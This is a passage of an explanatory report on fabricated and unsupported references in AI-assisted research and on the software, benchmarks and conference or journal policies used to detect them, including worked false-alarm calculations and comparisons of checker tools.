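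Once a fabricated reference is published, other authors can copy it without using AI. Zhao and colleagues found titles in Google Scholar that appear in papers' reference lists but match no real publication. The number of these titles has risen steeply since 2024. A researcher who looks one up finds an entry and may take it as proof that the work exists.

Literature reviews are a particular concern because doctors and guideline committees rely on them. Topaz and colleagues found a fabrication rate 57% higher in reviews than in other papers, and Topaz said in a statement reported by HealthDay that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references. Both teams measured errors in papers, so it is an inference that an invented study changes a clinical guideline and then a patient's treatment. The greater danger is probably that a guideline committee accepts a review's summary without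 opening its sources, because a committee that looked for the invented study would find nothing to read.

The effect on later AI systems is also inferred. Developers train language models on many of the same open papers, so a model may learn a fabricated reference as if it were real. If ten papers have copied a fabricated reference, it looks like a well-known work in the training text. Ansari's depth-estimation example fits this account, but ordinary copying could also explain it.

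None of these studies measured the hours that readers and editors lose to invented references, but individual cases give some idea of the work. Johnston checks suspicious references by hand, which she did not do before 2025. Sakai and colleagues had to search by hand through references in 2,950 papers to confirm 295 cases.

### Whether researchers check

Every fabricated reference in print is one that somebody failed to check, because looking it up would have shown that it did not exist. Knowing about the problem is not enough to prevent it. Topaz began his audit after an AI tool put a fabricated source into his own work, and he told Fortune (2026) that he was embarrassed because he studies AI and knows about hallucinations. The NeurIPS authors also had reason to know about the problem, since they work in the field that builds these models.

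Authors may also believe that they have checked their references. The team behind the dental paper that miscited Cabanac had used ChatGPT to help find sources. One member told Naddaf and Quill that the team had independently reviewed and verified all of ChatGPT's suggestions, and that the corrupted reference had slipped in during drafting.

Less experienced authors seem to let more errors through. Zhao and colleagues compared papers that had fabricated references with similar papers that didn't. In the first group, the last author had published fewer papers up to 2022, by 62% for arXiv papers and 27% for PubMed Central papers. Large teams also had lower fabrication rates than small ones. Experienced authors may recognize that a title is wrong, and a larger team has more people to notice it. But junior authors and small teams may simply use AI more, so these figures don't measure checking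 alone.

A visible reference may discourage checking. About a third of the NeurIPS fabrications had an identifier that led to a real but different paper, and Ansari argues that reviewers who see a working link assume the rest is correct. This is plausible, but Ansari classified the references and did not observe reviewers. The judges in the OpenScholar study worked too quickly to have opened more than a few of the cited papers.

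The number of fabricated references is also a poor measure of how often authors check, because it depends on the tool. Suppose an author copies ten references from a model without opening any of them. If the model invents 20% of its references, as GPT-4o did in the mental health reviews, there is an 89% chance that at least one is fabricated. At 0.7%, the rate for the biomedical search agents that Jeong tested, the chance is only 7%. But 15.9% of the real papers those agents cited did not support the claim at all, so there would still be about an 82% chance of at least one unsupporting citation. (These calculations treat the errors as independent.)

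Both audits end by February 2026, so they can't show whether the rise continued. In late November, the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Better tools could eliminate them even if authors check their references no more than before. Readers would then have to open the cited paper to discover that nobody had checked it.

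## 2025 to 2026: checking whether millions of references exist

Few people look up every reference in a list. Rao and colleagues cite a survey in which 77% of peer reviewers did not check references thoroughly. Journals, conferences and preprint servers now use software for a first check. The software's main weakness is that it also flags real works. Because fabricated references are rare, these false alarms can far outnumber correct detections even when the false-alarm rate is low.

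### How a checker works

Checkers differ in detail, but a complete one goes through these steps:

1. The program converts the manuscript to text, splits the reference list into entries, and splits each entry into fields such as authors, title, year, journal and DOI.
2. It tests whether the DOI or web address leads anywhere.
3. It searches bibliographic databases for the title. The open-source tool in *CheckIfExist* (2026), for example, uses Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, and two free indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex.
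4. It compares the reference with the closest record it finds and scores how well the fields agree.
5. A language model examines the doubtful cases. In RefChecker, one of five tools that Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compared, the model searches the web and the program then checks the details again.
6. A person looks up whatever is still in doubt.

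*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) adapts these steps for teachers marking computing dissertations, who can do them by hand or with an ordinary chatbot. According to the paper, checking whether each reference exists catches most complete fabrications. Teachers then check the authors, year and page numbers of the references that pass.

The comparison in step 4 has to be approximate, because requiring an exact match would flag real papers that were cited incompletely. For example, a manuscript might cite "Tarovel for high blood pressure in older adults" by Chen and Osei, while the closest record adds "a randomized trial" to the title and Park as a third author. If the manuscript instead gave the authors as Miller and Grant, the checker should flag the reference, but the mismatch wouldn't show whether someone had miscopied a real reference or a model had invented one with a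 familiar title.

The author list is the most useful field for detecting fabricated references. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) found that its tool most often exposed one because the listed authors matched no actual publication. A similar title was weak evidence that a reference was real, and a matching journal was weaker still. We would expect this from models that invent plausible titles and place them in real journals.

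### Why rare errors are hard to find

The *Lancet* letter described earlier reported 4,046 fabricated references in papers with 125.6 million references, or about one in 31,000. A checker that caught every fabricated reference but wrongly flagged one real reference in a thousand would raise about 125,600 false alarms, or 31 for each fabricated reference. Only 3% of its flags would be right.

A second stage can change this a great deal. Suppose it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the fabricated references:

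| | Real references flagged | Fabricated references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 125,600 | 4,046 | 3% |
| After the second stage | 1,256 | 3,844 | 75% |

At five minutes per flag, a person would need about 10,800 hours to check the flags from the first stage and 425 hours to check those from the second. The second stage saves this time but misses 202 fabricated references.

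The second stage helps this much only if it uses different evidence. If the first stage flagged a real book because no database lists it, searching the same databases again will give the same wrong answer.

Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, told 林 (2026) in the interview *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?") that false alarms were the team's hardest technical problem. The team's precision of 91% implies that about 360 of the 4,046 flags were false alarms. The software checked 97.1 million references, so it raised roughly one false alarm for every 270,000, a far lower rate than the one in a thousand in the example.

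The calculation also depends on how common fabrication is, and the *Lancet* figure is probably a minimum. If 0.27% of references are fabricated, as Zhao and colleagues estimated for recent biomedical papers, the first stage alone would be right 73% of the time.

### Five tools on the same references

Available tools flag far more than one in a thousand real references. Badalova and Mayr checked 104 references from three documents by hand and found problems with 33 and none with the other 71. They then ran five of the tools on all 104.

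| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference but also flagged half the real ones. HalRef did no better than chance, flagging about three-quarters of both the problem references and the real ones. HalRef is designed for PDFs in the format of ACL, the language-processing conference, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

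The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document. Real works with a wrong title, author or DOI also counted as problems. Still, the false-alarm rates are too high for sampling error to explain, and the tools' flags would be wrong much more often on ordinary manuscripts, where fewer references are faulty. If 2% of references were faulty instead of 32%, only about one in 23 of Hallucinator's flags would be right.

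Badalova and Mayr trace the mistakes to faulty extraction from PDFs, incomplete records and gaps in the databases. An extraction error can join two references into a title that no database contains. Books, reports and old papers are hard to find because article databases cover them unevenly and many have no DOI. Works in other languages are also hard to find because an author may translate the title into English while the database keeps the original.

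### Models as checkers

In *HALLMARK*, a larger test that shows what language models add to reference checking, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) gave checkers 1,119 references, slightly more than half of them faulty. The faults ranged from a made-up DOI to a title one or two words away from a real one. Some models judged each reference from memory, while others could search databases up to five times. The researchers also tested their own program, bibtex-updater, which uses fixed rules to label each reference as verified, hallucinated or uncertain. In a two-stage version, only the uncertain references went on to a language model.

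The last column below applies the measured rates to a set of manuscripts in which 2% of references are faulty, the share that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

| Checker | Faulty references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Share of flags right at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 92% | 16% | 10% |
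| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater | 82% | 5% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases helped it catch more faulty references but also made it flag more real ones. The model tended to flag a reference if even one database had no match, and real papers are often missing from at least one. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if it is missing from all the databases or if its details contradict a record. If it is missing from just one, they recommend having a person check it.

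The two-stage version did best, but at a realistic rate of faults, about two in three of its flags would still be wrong. Kim and colleagues treat its score as an upper limit because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the test. Most of the faulty references in the test were also artificial, and real ones may be harder to spot. Rao and colleagues describe another benchmark, CiteAudit, on which GPT-5.2's F1 for detecting fake references fell from 96% on generated examples to 33% on real cases.

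For nearly every model, the hardest cases were titles with a word or two changed and real titles paired with another paper's authors. A model that can't look up references can catch these only if it has memorized the exact record. A program that retrieves the record can compare the author names, which is probably why they were so informative in *Hallucination Detector*.

Recent papers caused many false alarms because models treated unfamiliar work as fake. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41% of the somewhat older ones in the main test. Databases also take time to add new papers, so a search doesn't always show whether a paper exists. Changing only the wording of the instructions shifted a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. The newest models in the main test were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and later ones may do better.

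The ranking depends on what counts as a hallucination. If flagging a real work cited with wrong details counts as a false accusation, bibtex-updater alone beats the two-stage version. Conferences haven't agreed on a definition.

### Web links that never existed

Web pages have no central register, so checking a link takes a different method. In their April 2026 study, Rao and colleagues requested each cited address and counted it as dead if the server returned an error or didn't respond, unless the page blocked automated visitors. Then they looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant the page had once existed, and they classified addresses without one as hallucinated.

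They applied this to answers that ten models and agents had given to the research tasks in *DeepResearch Bench*. These are five of the ten:

| Model or agent | Links | Dead | Apparently never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
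| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |

Across all ten systems, 5 to 18% of links were dead and 3 to 13% had apparently never existed. Gemini's agent cited about 113 links per report, so a typical report had around 15 invented ones. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had once worked, which suggests it had found real pages through an outdated index. None of GPT-4o's dead links had an archived copy.

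Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than models with ordinary search, at 10.7% compared with 4.8%. But Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models, so the difference may come from Gemini's agent alone. The researchers call their estimates lower bounds, but the estimates could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented.

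On a second set of expert questions, 8.2% of 168,021 links from three newer models were dead. The share ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst in medicine, where 17.4% of its links were dead.

The team then gave the same three models a tool called urlhealth, an 83-line program that performs this check, and let them replace bad links before finishing an answer. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1's 16.0% was about twice its rate of 8.5% on the full set of questions, so its improvement may be larger than usual.

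The tool couldn't classify 10 to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block programs. When the researchers opened 600 such links from the original answers in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, up to about 2% of all links in the corrected answers could be dead but undetected. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, ran the check but kept proposing addresses that had failed, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

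Another way to avoid the problem is to stop the model from writing references. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references and found that academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit almost never invent them. These tools retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code instead of a language model. The remaining errors are small mistakes copied from the index and citations of real papers for claims those papers don't support.

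### Who screens, and what happens to authors

Computer science conferences have gone furthest in checking references. The machine-learning conference ICLR received 19,525 submissions for 2026 and checked their references against several databases and the web. Its program chairs report a "significant false positive rate", caused partly by translated titles. Area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, reviewed the flags first, and the program chairs then checked them all again, so at least three people examined each flagged paper. The chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication and let authors appeal. They rejected 779 papers for breaking rules of all kinds, but did not say how many had fabricated references.

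ACL checked the references in the final versions of papers it had already accepted for 2026. Software flagged suspicious references, senior committee members confirmed that the works did not exist, and the chairs rejected more than 100 papers just before publication. Authors who still want to publish must resubmit through the normal process. For EMNLP 2026, the detection company GPTZero agreed to screen every reference in every submission. The penalty could include banning all of a paper's authors from that year's conference and the next.

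The preprint server arXiv announced in May 2026 that it would suspend authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output. Examples quoted by 404 Media include fabricated references and a chatbot's leftover remarks to the user. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the server uses a detection algorithm and complaints from readers. After their suspension, some authors must submit work that has passed peer review, and arXiv typically lifts this condition after three such papers.

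Critics quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) support the penalty but doubt that arXiv can enforce it. The number of submissions makes this a serious concern. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier, and almost 9,000 support tickets. If each paper had 40 references, a checker with a false-alarm rate of 4% would wrongly flag about 65,000 references a month. In October arXiv limited how often authors can submit, partly to gain time to improve its moderation tools. Sigurðsson warned that such tools quickly become obsolete as models change and users adapt.

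Journals also check references. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, told 林 in July that the journal's software screens new submissions for references it can't verify, and that further checks follow during editing. The journal rejects papers with inappropriate hallucinated references, even those it had initially accepted. Kleinert added that current tools can't reliably recognize realistic fakes. The *Science* journals also use automated checks, and 李 and 梅 cite a spokesperson who said the journals had found no fabricated references in their published papers. This is reassuring only if the checks catch most fabrications.

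### The risk of false accusation

Kim and colleagues point out that a flag is an accusation against a named author, and that at realistic rates most flags are wrong. They want editors to investigate each flag and never treat it as a finding in itself. ICLR and ACL followed this principle, but human reviewers can still fail to find a real work because it is obscure. The author is often best placed to settle the question by producing a copy, so a right of appeal protects honest authors and takes little work. The wording of a rule matters too, since the EMNLP policy, as GPTZero describes it, covers any "unverifiable" reference, which could include a real one.

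A penalty can be unfair even when a flagged reference really does not exist, because arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible and one may have added the reference without the others' knowledge. Sigurðsson said that arXiv would not suspend a collaboration of thousands for one member's paper and would leave the main sanction to the collaboration. arXiv also makes an exception for people listed as authors without their consent.

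The harder disagreement is over whether one fabricated reference discredits the rest of a paper. ACL's chairs argue that it compromises the whole document, whether a person or a model invented it. arXiv's ban is based on the similar reasoning that if authors didn't check the output, readers can't trust anything else in the paper. A statistics blog post, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), discusses whether conferences should reject such papers, retract them or let the authors correct them. It describes NeurIPS's leadership as apparently undecided about the affected 2025 papers. NeurIPS's 2026 guidelines make authors responsible for verifying their citations. ACL's position is easier to defend as a deterrent than as a judgment of each paper, because an author can copy one bad reference into otherwise careful work.

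Some of the strictest rules come from China. 岳 (2026), in *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现* ("AI invents historical sources and forges references"), describes a policy that the journal *Science Technology and Engineering* announced in October 2026. The journal will retract published papers with forged references and refuse all the authors' work for three to five years, or permanently. It may also inform their employers and funders. Its definition of forgery includes listing works the authors haven't read and deliberately citing a real paper for something it doesn't say. Software that only checks whether a reference exists can't detect either practice.

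## 2025 to 2026: checking support automatically and making answers easier to check

To find real papers cited for claims they don't support, someone has to compare each claim with the text of its source. This took Rashkin and colleagues' trained raters over a minute per answer, even on general-knowledge subjects, so people can't check everything that research agents write. Developers have therefore built programs that do the comparison and assistants whose answers require less checking.

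### Judging an answer against a supplied document

Google's FACTS Grounding, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a model's answers stick to a document it is given. The test has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and an instruction to use nothing else. An answer passes only if the document supports every claim in it that needs support. Three language models judged each answer, and a model's score was the share of its answers that each judge accepted, averaged across the three.

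A vague answer can easily pass such a test. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell could reply that the company had faced challenges. The three judges therefore also decide whether the answer addresses the request, and an answer fails if all three agree that it doesn't. This rule lowered scores by 1 to 5%.

In December 2025 Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the requests but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They compared the new judges with human ratings of 320 answers. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

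| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly rejected (of 252) | Share of rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 40% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human raters 76% of the time, and GPT-5 agreed 72% of the time. A program that accepted every answer would have agreed 79% of the time but caught no ungrounded answers, so Cheng and colleagues chose their judges by a score that gives grounded and ungrounded answers equal weight. Even so, more than half of each judge's rejections were false alarms, and GPT-5 missed a third of the ungrounded answers. Some of the disagreements may be the raters' mistakes, since a person can also overlook one wrong detail in a long answer.

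The judges are more useful for comparing models than for warning a reader about a particular answer. Their absolute scores are also doubtful, because they accepted an average of 70% of the 320 answers, while the human raters accepted 79%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro led the grounding test in December 2025 with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it was 13 points better at answering from memory and 20 points better with web search. Keeping to a document seems to be a separate skill from knowing or finding facts. Developers have since replaced all these models.

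The software company Vectara has run a similar leaderboard since 2023. Models summarize articles, and a detection model called HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, with anything below 0.5 counted as a hallucination. Like MiniCheck, HHEM is a trained checker, not a general-purpose model. Such detectors struggle with subtle cases. Even the best were right only about half the time on summaries chosen because detectors disagreed about them. Tamber, Bao and colleagues cite these limits in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* as the reason for Vectara's newer judge, FaithJudge, a language model given human-annotated summaries as examples.

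The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4.1 had a rate of 11.9%, yet it failed 54% of the requests in FACTS Grounding. The two tests use different tasks and define failure differently, so a rate from one leaderboard is weak evidence of how often a model will go wrong elsewhere.

Neither leaderboard is a good guide to performance on scientific papers. FACTS Grounding excludes requests that need expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning. In the tests described earlier, SourceCheckup's verdicts matched those of three doctors 88% of the time, but GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of only 59% on answers to expert-written questions. In Jeong's audit, two strong judges estimated the share of unsupported citations at 15.9% and 10.6%. Anyone who uses a judge on scientific text therefore needs to test it on a sample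 from the same field.

### Whether a warning sign works on another model

Measuring how closely an answer resembles its sources takes less computation. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this approach on 5,767 answers from six older models, in which people had already marked the hallucinations. A small embedding model compared the meaning of the question, each retrieved passage and each sentence of the answer. The program linked a passage to a sentence, to the question or to another passage if their similarity was at least 0.4. Answers scored higher when more of their sentences had links to passages.

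If the method worked, grounded answers would score higher than hallucinated ones. They did for only three of the six models:

| Model | Answers with a hallucination | Average score of grounded answers minus hallucinated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 40.2% | +0.029 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | +0.016 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% | +0.007 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.1% | −0.008 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | −0.010 |
| GPT-4 | 4.4% | −0.038 |

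Two examples suggest why. Llama-2-13B answered a question about a phone message by mentioning a SIM card, which none of the passages did, and the program gave the answer the lowest possible score. GPT-4 added unsupported material to an answer about cleaning a laptop keyboard, but the program gave that answer the highest possible score because its wording was so close to the passages. Similar wording shows that a sentence is on the same subject as its source, but the source may still not support it. For example, "Tarovel lowered blood pressure by 18 units" closely resembles a report that gives the figure as 8, even though the report contradicts it.

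Shen concludes that the signal reverses between families of models. The evidence for this is weak, because the differences are tiny and the test set had only 146 answers from GPT-4, about six of which would contain hallucinations at its usual rate. Shen also reports that reversing the score for the GPT and Mistral models raised the method's AUROC from 0.556 to 0.669. (AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random grounded one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) But within each family the AUROC was close to 0.5. Most of the improvement must therefore come from separating the Llama models, which hallucinated more than twice as often, from the others, rather than from detecting hallucinations within a family.

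The study found that this signal was nearly useless on all six models. This is also a reason to retest any detector when the model that writes the answers changes, since models that write better may make mistakes that look more like their sources.

### Collecting evidence until there is enough

These methods all compare an answer with text that someone has already supplied. Checking a claim against the whole literature also requires finding the right papers and deciding when to stop looking. ProClaim, the claim-checking agent mentioned earlier, does this in a loop:

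1. A language model searches PubMed and Semantic Scholar for papers about the claim.
2. A smaller model reads the papers, extracts relevant facts and labels each one as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral. The program stores the facts and their sources in a file outside the main model's prompt.
3. A judge scores the stored evidence from 0 to 1 for whether it is sufficient. If the score is below 0.8, the main model reads what it has and searches again, for up to four rounds.
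4. The main model decides that the literature supports the claim, that it refutes the claim, or that the answer is uncertain.

The judge in the third step is a tiny neural network. It uses ten measurements, such as how closely the papers match the claim and how far they appear to support or contradict it. Its developers trained it on 279 claims from a later version of SciFact.

ProClaim agreed with experts on 75% of 419 claims with its own search and 80% with the Librarian's. *EMBL AI Librarian* also reports results for a simpler verifier, which read the retrieved evidence once and gave a verdict, scoring 51% with ordinary search and 66% with the Librarian's. Better retrieval therefore helped the simpler verifier more, but ProClaim's loop still added 14 points when both systems used the Librarian.

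*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later expanded the test to 718 claims from five databases, covering fields that include nuclear physics and astronomy. ProClaim agreed with the labels on 73% of them. Two general-purpose agents, Claude Code and Codex, each scored 68% with paper-search tools.

That lead comes entirely from physics and astronomy. Judging from the results by database, all three agents agreed with the labels on about 77% of the biology claims. On the nuclear physics claims, ProClaim scored 52%, while the other two scored about 20% because they declined to answer most of them. Over the whole test, ProClaim was wrong about as often as Claude Code, on roughly 15% of claims. It had higher coverage and similar precision.

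The paper also shows that one source is often not enough to tell whether a claim is true. Ai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one abstract that experts had used as a reference for each of 406 biology claims. Its verdicts agreed with the databases 60.3% of the time, and 52.2% when it was given five retrieved abstracts instead. In both cases the model rejected too many claims because it treated the absence of support as evidence against them. The decisive evidence may have been in the full text or in another paper, so the first result doesn't mean that the model misread 40% of the abstracts. A model can be right that an abstract doesn't support a claim and still mislead a reader who wants to know whether the claim is true.

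To find out which parts of the loop matter, the team ran further tests on 200 of the claims. The main model scored 65% when it read the abstracts of the papers ProClaim had found, 70% when it read the full texts where available, and 77% when it read only the extracted facts. Extraction evidently removed more distraction than useful detail, at least for claims as simple as "CSK directly activates SRC". It might lose more useful detail when the claim is a sentence from a review that depends on dose, age group and length of treatment.

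The stopping judge also helped. ProClaim scored 77% with the trained judge and 65% when told to use all four rounds. A judge that gave random scores reached about 70%, so only part of the 12-point gain came from the trained judge's scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well in the judge's role as the trained model, which is far smaller and cheaper to run.

The labels come from the databases' curators, who accepted, rejected or later withdrew each entry, so they reflect current expert opinion and can be wrong. For three of the databases, Ai and colleagues removed claims that a model could answer correctly from memory, so the scores understate how well ProClaim would do on a typical set of claims.

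### Returning passages instead of prose

A system can also avoid unsupported sentences by quoting papers instead of writing its own text. ACL-Verbatim, which Recski and colleagues built for language-processing papers, answers a query with exact passages from about 114,000 papers. A search program finds sections that may be relevant, then a model marks the words that answer the query, and the reader sees only those words.

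The team trained a 150-million-parameter model to do the marking, using about 21,000 examples labelled by a much larger model, Qwen 3.6 35B. They compared its choices with their own on 100 sections, of which 53 contained nothing relevant. In the results below, precision is the share of words marked by the model that the researchers had also marked, and recall is the share of the researchers' marked words that the model found.

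| Model | Word precision | Word recall | F1 | Seconds per section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-Verbatim's small model | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6 | 0.47 |
| GLM-5 | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7 | 1.04 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B (its teacher) | 39.4% | 57.4% | 46.7 | 1.20 |
| Mistral Small, told to select more text | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6 | 1.07 |

The small model did best overall, mainly because it left more sections unmarked (60, compared with 35 for Mistral). For example, one query asked how many training examples remained after downsampling in a study of hate speech. The search returned a section with many numbers about a hate speech dataset, but none about downsampling. The small model marked nothing, while several larger ones marked irrelevant numbers.

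The lead is uncertain because the 100 sections came from only 20 queries, which a language model wrote. The researchers did the labelling themselves and could not measure how much they agreed with each other. The model also missed more than half of the words the researchers considered relevant, so a reader who relied on it would often get an incomplete answer.

Recski and colleagues call the system hallucination-free, which is true in the narrow sense that it adds no words of its own, apart from errors in converting the PDFs. But an exact passage can still be irrelevant, or misleading without the sentence after it. If one sentence in the tarovel report gave the drug's effect as an 8-unit drop in blood pressure, and the next reported that the effect disappeared within a month, returning only the first would mislead readers. The system also can't return passages that the search misses. For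 one test query, which a language model had written from a 1991 paper on parsing, none of the five sections that the search returned came from that paper.

ACL-Verbatim's larger limitation is that it can't synthesize findings. If two trials disagree, it can show a sentence from each, but the reader has to notice the disagreement and work out whether the doses explain it. This is a good tradeoff for finding a number or a definition, since a quotation takes seconds to check. But synthesis is the longest part of a literature review, and ACL-Verbatim only helps with the search. The EMBL Librarian is a compromise that retrieves exact sentences and then uses a model to write an answer from them. Readers can compare the answer with the sentences, but the answer may again go beyond what the sentences support.

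### Recording the evidence for each claim

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that deep research agents that write their own prose should record which passage each statement is based on. Many agents already keep a log of their searches, the papers they retrieved and the code they ran. A reader can see from the log that an agent opened the tarovel trial report, but not which of the forty sentences in the final summary depend on it. Running the agent again doesn't help, because it may make different choices.

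Their alternative is a stored network of claims and passages, in which each link has a type. The claim that tarovel lowered blood pressure by 8 units would have a "supports" link to a sentence in the trial report and a "contradicts" link to the review that gives the figure as 18. The agent would build and check these links while writing rather than afterward. They propose measuring how many claims have evidence attached, whether that evidence supports them, whether the record shows conflicts, and how much work it takes to check.

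The part about conflicts would add most to current practice. An ordinary citation points only to a source that agrees with the claim, so a reader can't tell whether the agent also found one that didn't. Many of the errors that Hirsch and colleagues traced in their study of research agents were citations that the last agent dropped or attached to the wrong statement. A link that stays with its claim would prevent some of these errors.

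But the same model would create the links, and it can attach the wrong passage as easily as the wrong reference. An agent could also score well on the number of claims with evidence by linking every sentence to something loosely related. Someone still has to judge whether the links are sound, but the record saves them time searching a thirty-page paper for the relevant line.

### The right paper, the right evidence and the right answer

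Most tests of literature assistants score the answer, the citation or the retrieved papers, so a system can do well on one while failing on another. *LitTraceQA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) requires all three together. Given a question and a list of papers, the system must return the right papers, the place in each paper that contains the evidence, and the right answer. The place can be a table, a figure, a passage, an equation or a sentence that cites earlier work.

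This standard is demanding because a system that got each of the three parts right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would succeed on only 73% of questions. To find which part failed, testers can supply the right papers or the right evidence and see whether the rest of the answer improves.

One question is how much two robot-control methods improved success rates, and on how many real-world tasks. In the papers, the improvements are 28% over 12 tasks and 42.5% over 4. Answering from memory, Claude gave about 25% over 4 tasks and about 18% over 6, and ChatGPT and Gemini also gave plausible but wrong figures. Such errors would be hard to spot without opening the papers, so Liu and colleagues don't accept an answer without its evidence.

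The public set has only 55 questions. The team has a further collection of 4,978, about two-thirds of which need more than one paper, but it still lacks documented human review. Nobody has yet published results for systems that can search, so the benchmark shows how to test an assistant but not how well current ones do. (All the models tested from memory failed on 62% of the larger collection, but the team had deliberately filtered out easier questions.)

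The scoring also needs work. For passages and equations, a system only has to give the right page, so it can get credit without finding the right sentence. It could also lose credit for a correct location because the annotations are inconsistent. In the robot example, they list the same sentence from an abstract once as a figure and once as text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they need to standardize the locations before a program can score them reliably.

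### What each method catches, costs and misses

| Method | What it catches | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model as judge | Many unsupported statements in a long answer | A model call for each answer or claim | A third to a half of ungrounded answers in the FACTS check |
| Small trained checker | Single claims that a document doesn't support | Under 1% of GPT-4's price for MiniCheck | Many expert-level claims |
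| Similarity score | Sentences on a different subject from the source | Almost nothing | Wrong details in familiar wording |
| ProClaim | Claims that the wider literature rejects | Up to four rounds of searching and reading per claim | Evidence it can't find, and complex qualifications |
| Exact passages | Nothing, but it prevents invented wording | About half a second per section | Missing context and disagreement between papers |
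| Claim-evidence records | Claims with no evidence, and recorded conflicts | Extra work while the agent writes | Wrong links, unless someone checks them |
| LitTraceQA | Right answers with the wrong paper or evidence | Detailed annotation of every question | Anything outside its set of questions |

These methods work best together. A lightweight checker can accept the claims that closely match their sources, and a stronger model can examine the rest. ProClaim is best reserved for the few claims on which a paper's argument depends. The final list for a person to read should still include some claims that every program accepted, for the reasons below.

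### Judges that share the writer's mistakes

A second model catches an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Jacovi and colleagues found that judge models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, so they used three judges from different companies. The newer version of the leaderboard uses two judges, both of which are also ranked on it.

Adding judges helps less if they miss the same errors. In the comparison with human ratings, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 51% of the ungrounded answers and GPT-5 missed 32%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only about 17%. If GPT-5 missed only answers that Gemini also missed, both would miss 32%, the same as GPT-5 alone. If an answer were rejected whenever either judge rejected it, and their mistakes were independent, the pair would also wrongly reject about 40% of the grounded answers.

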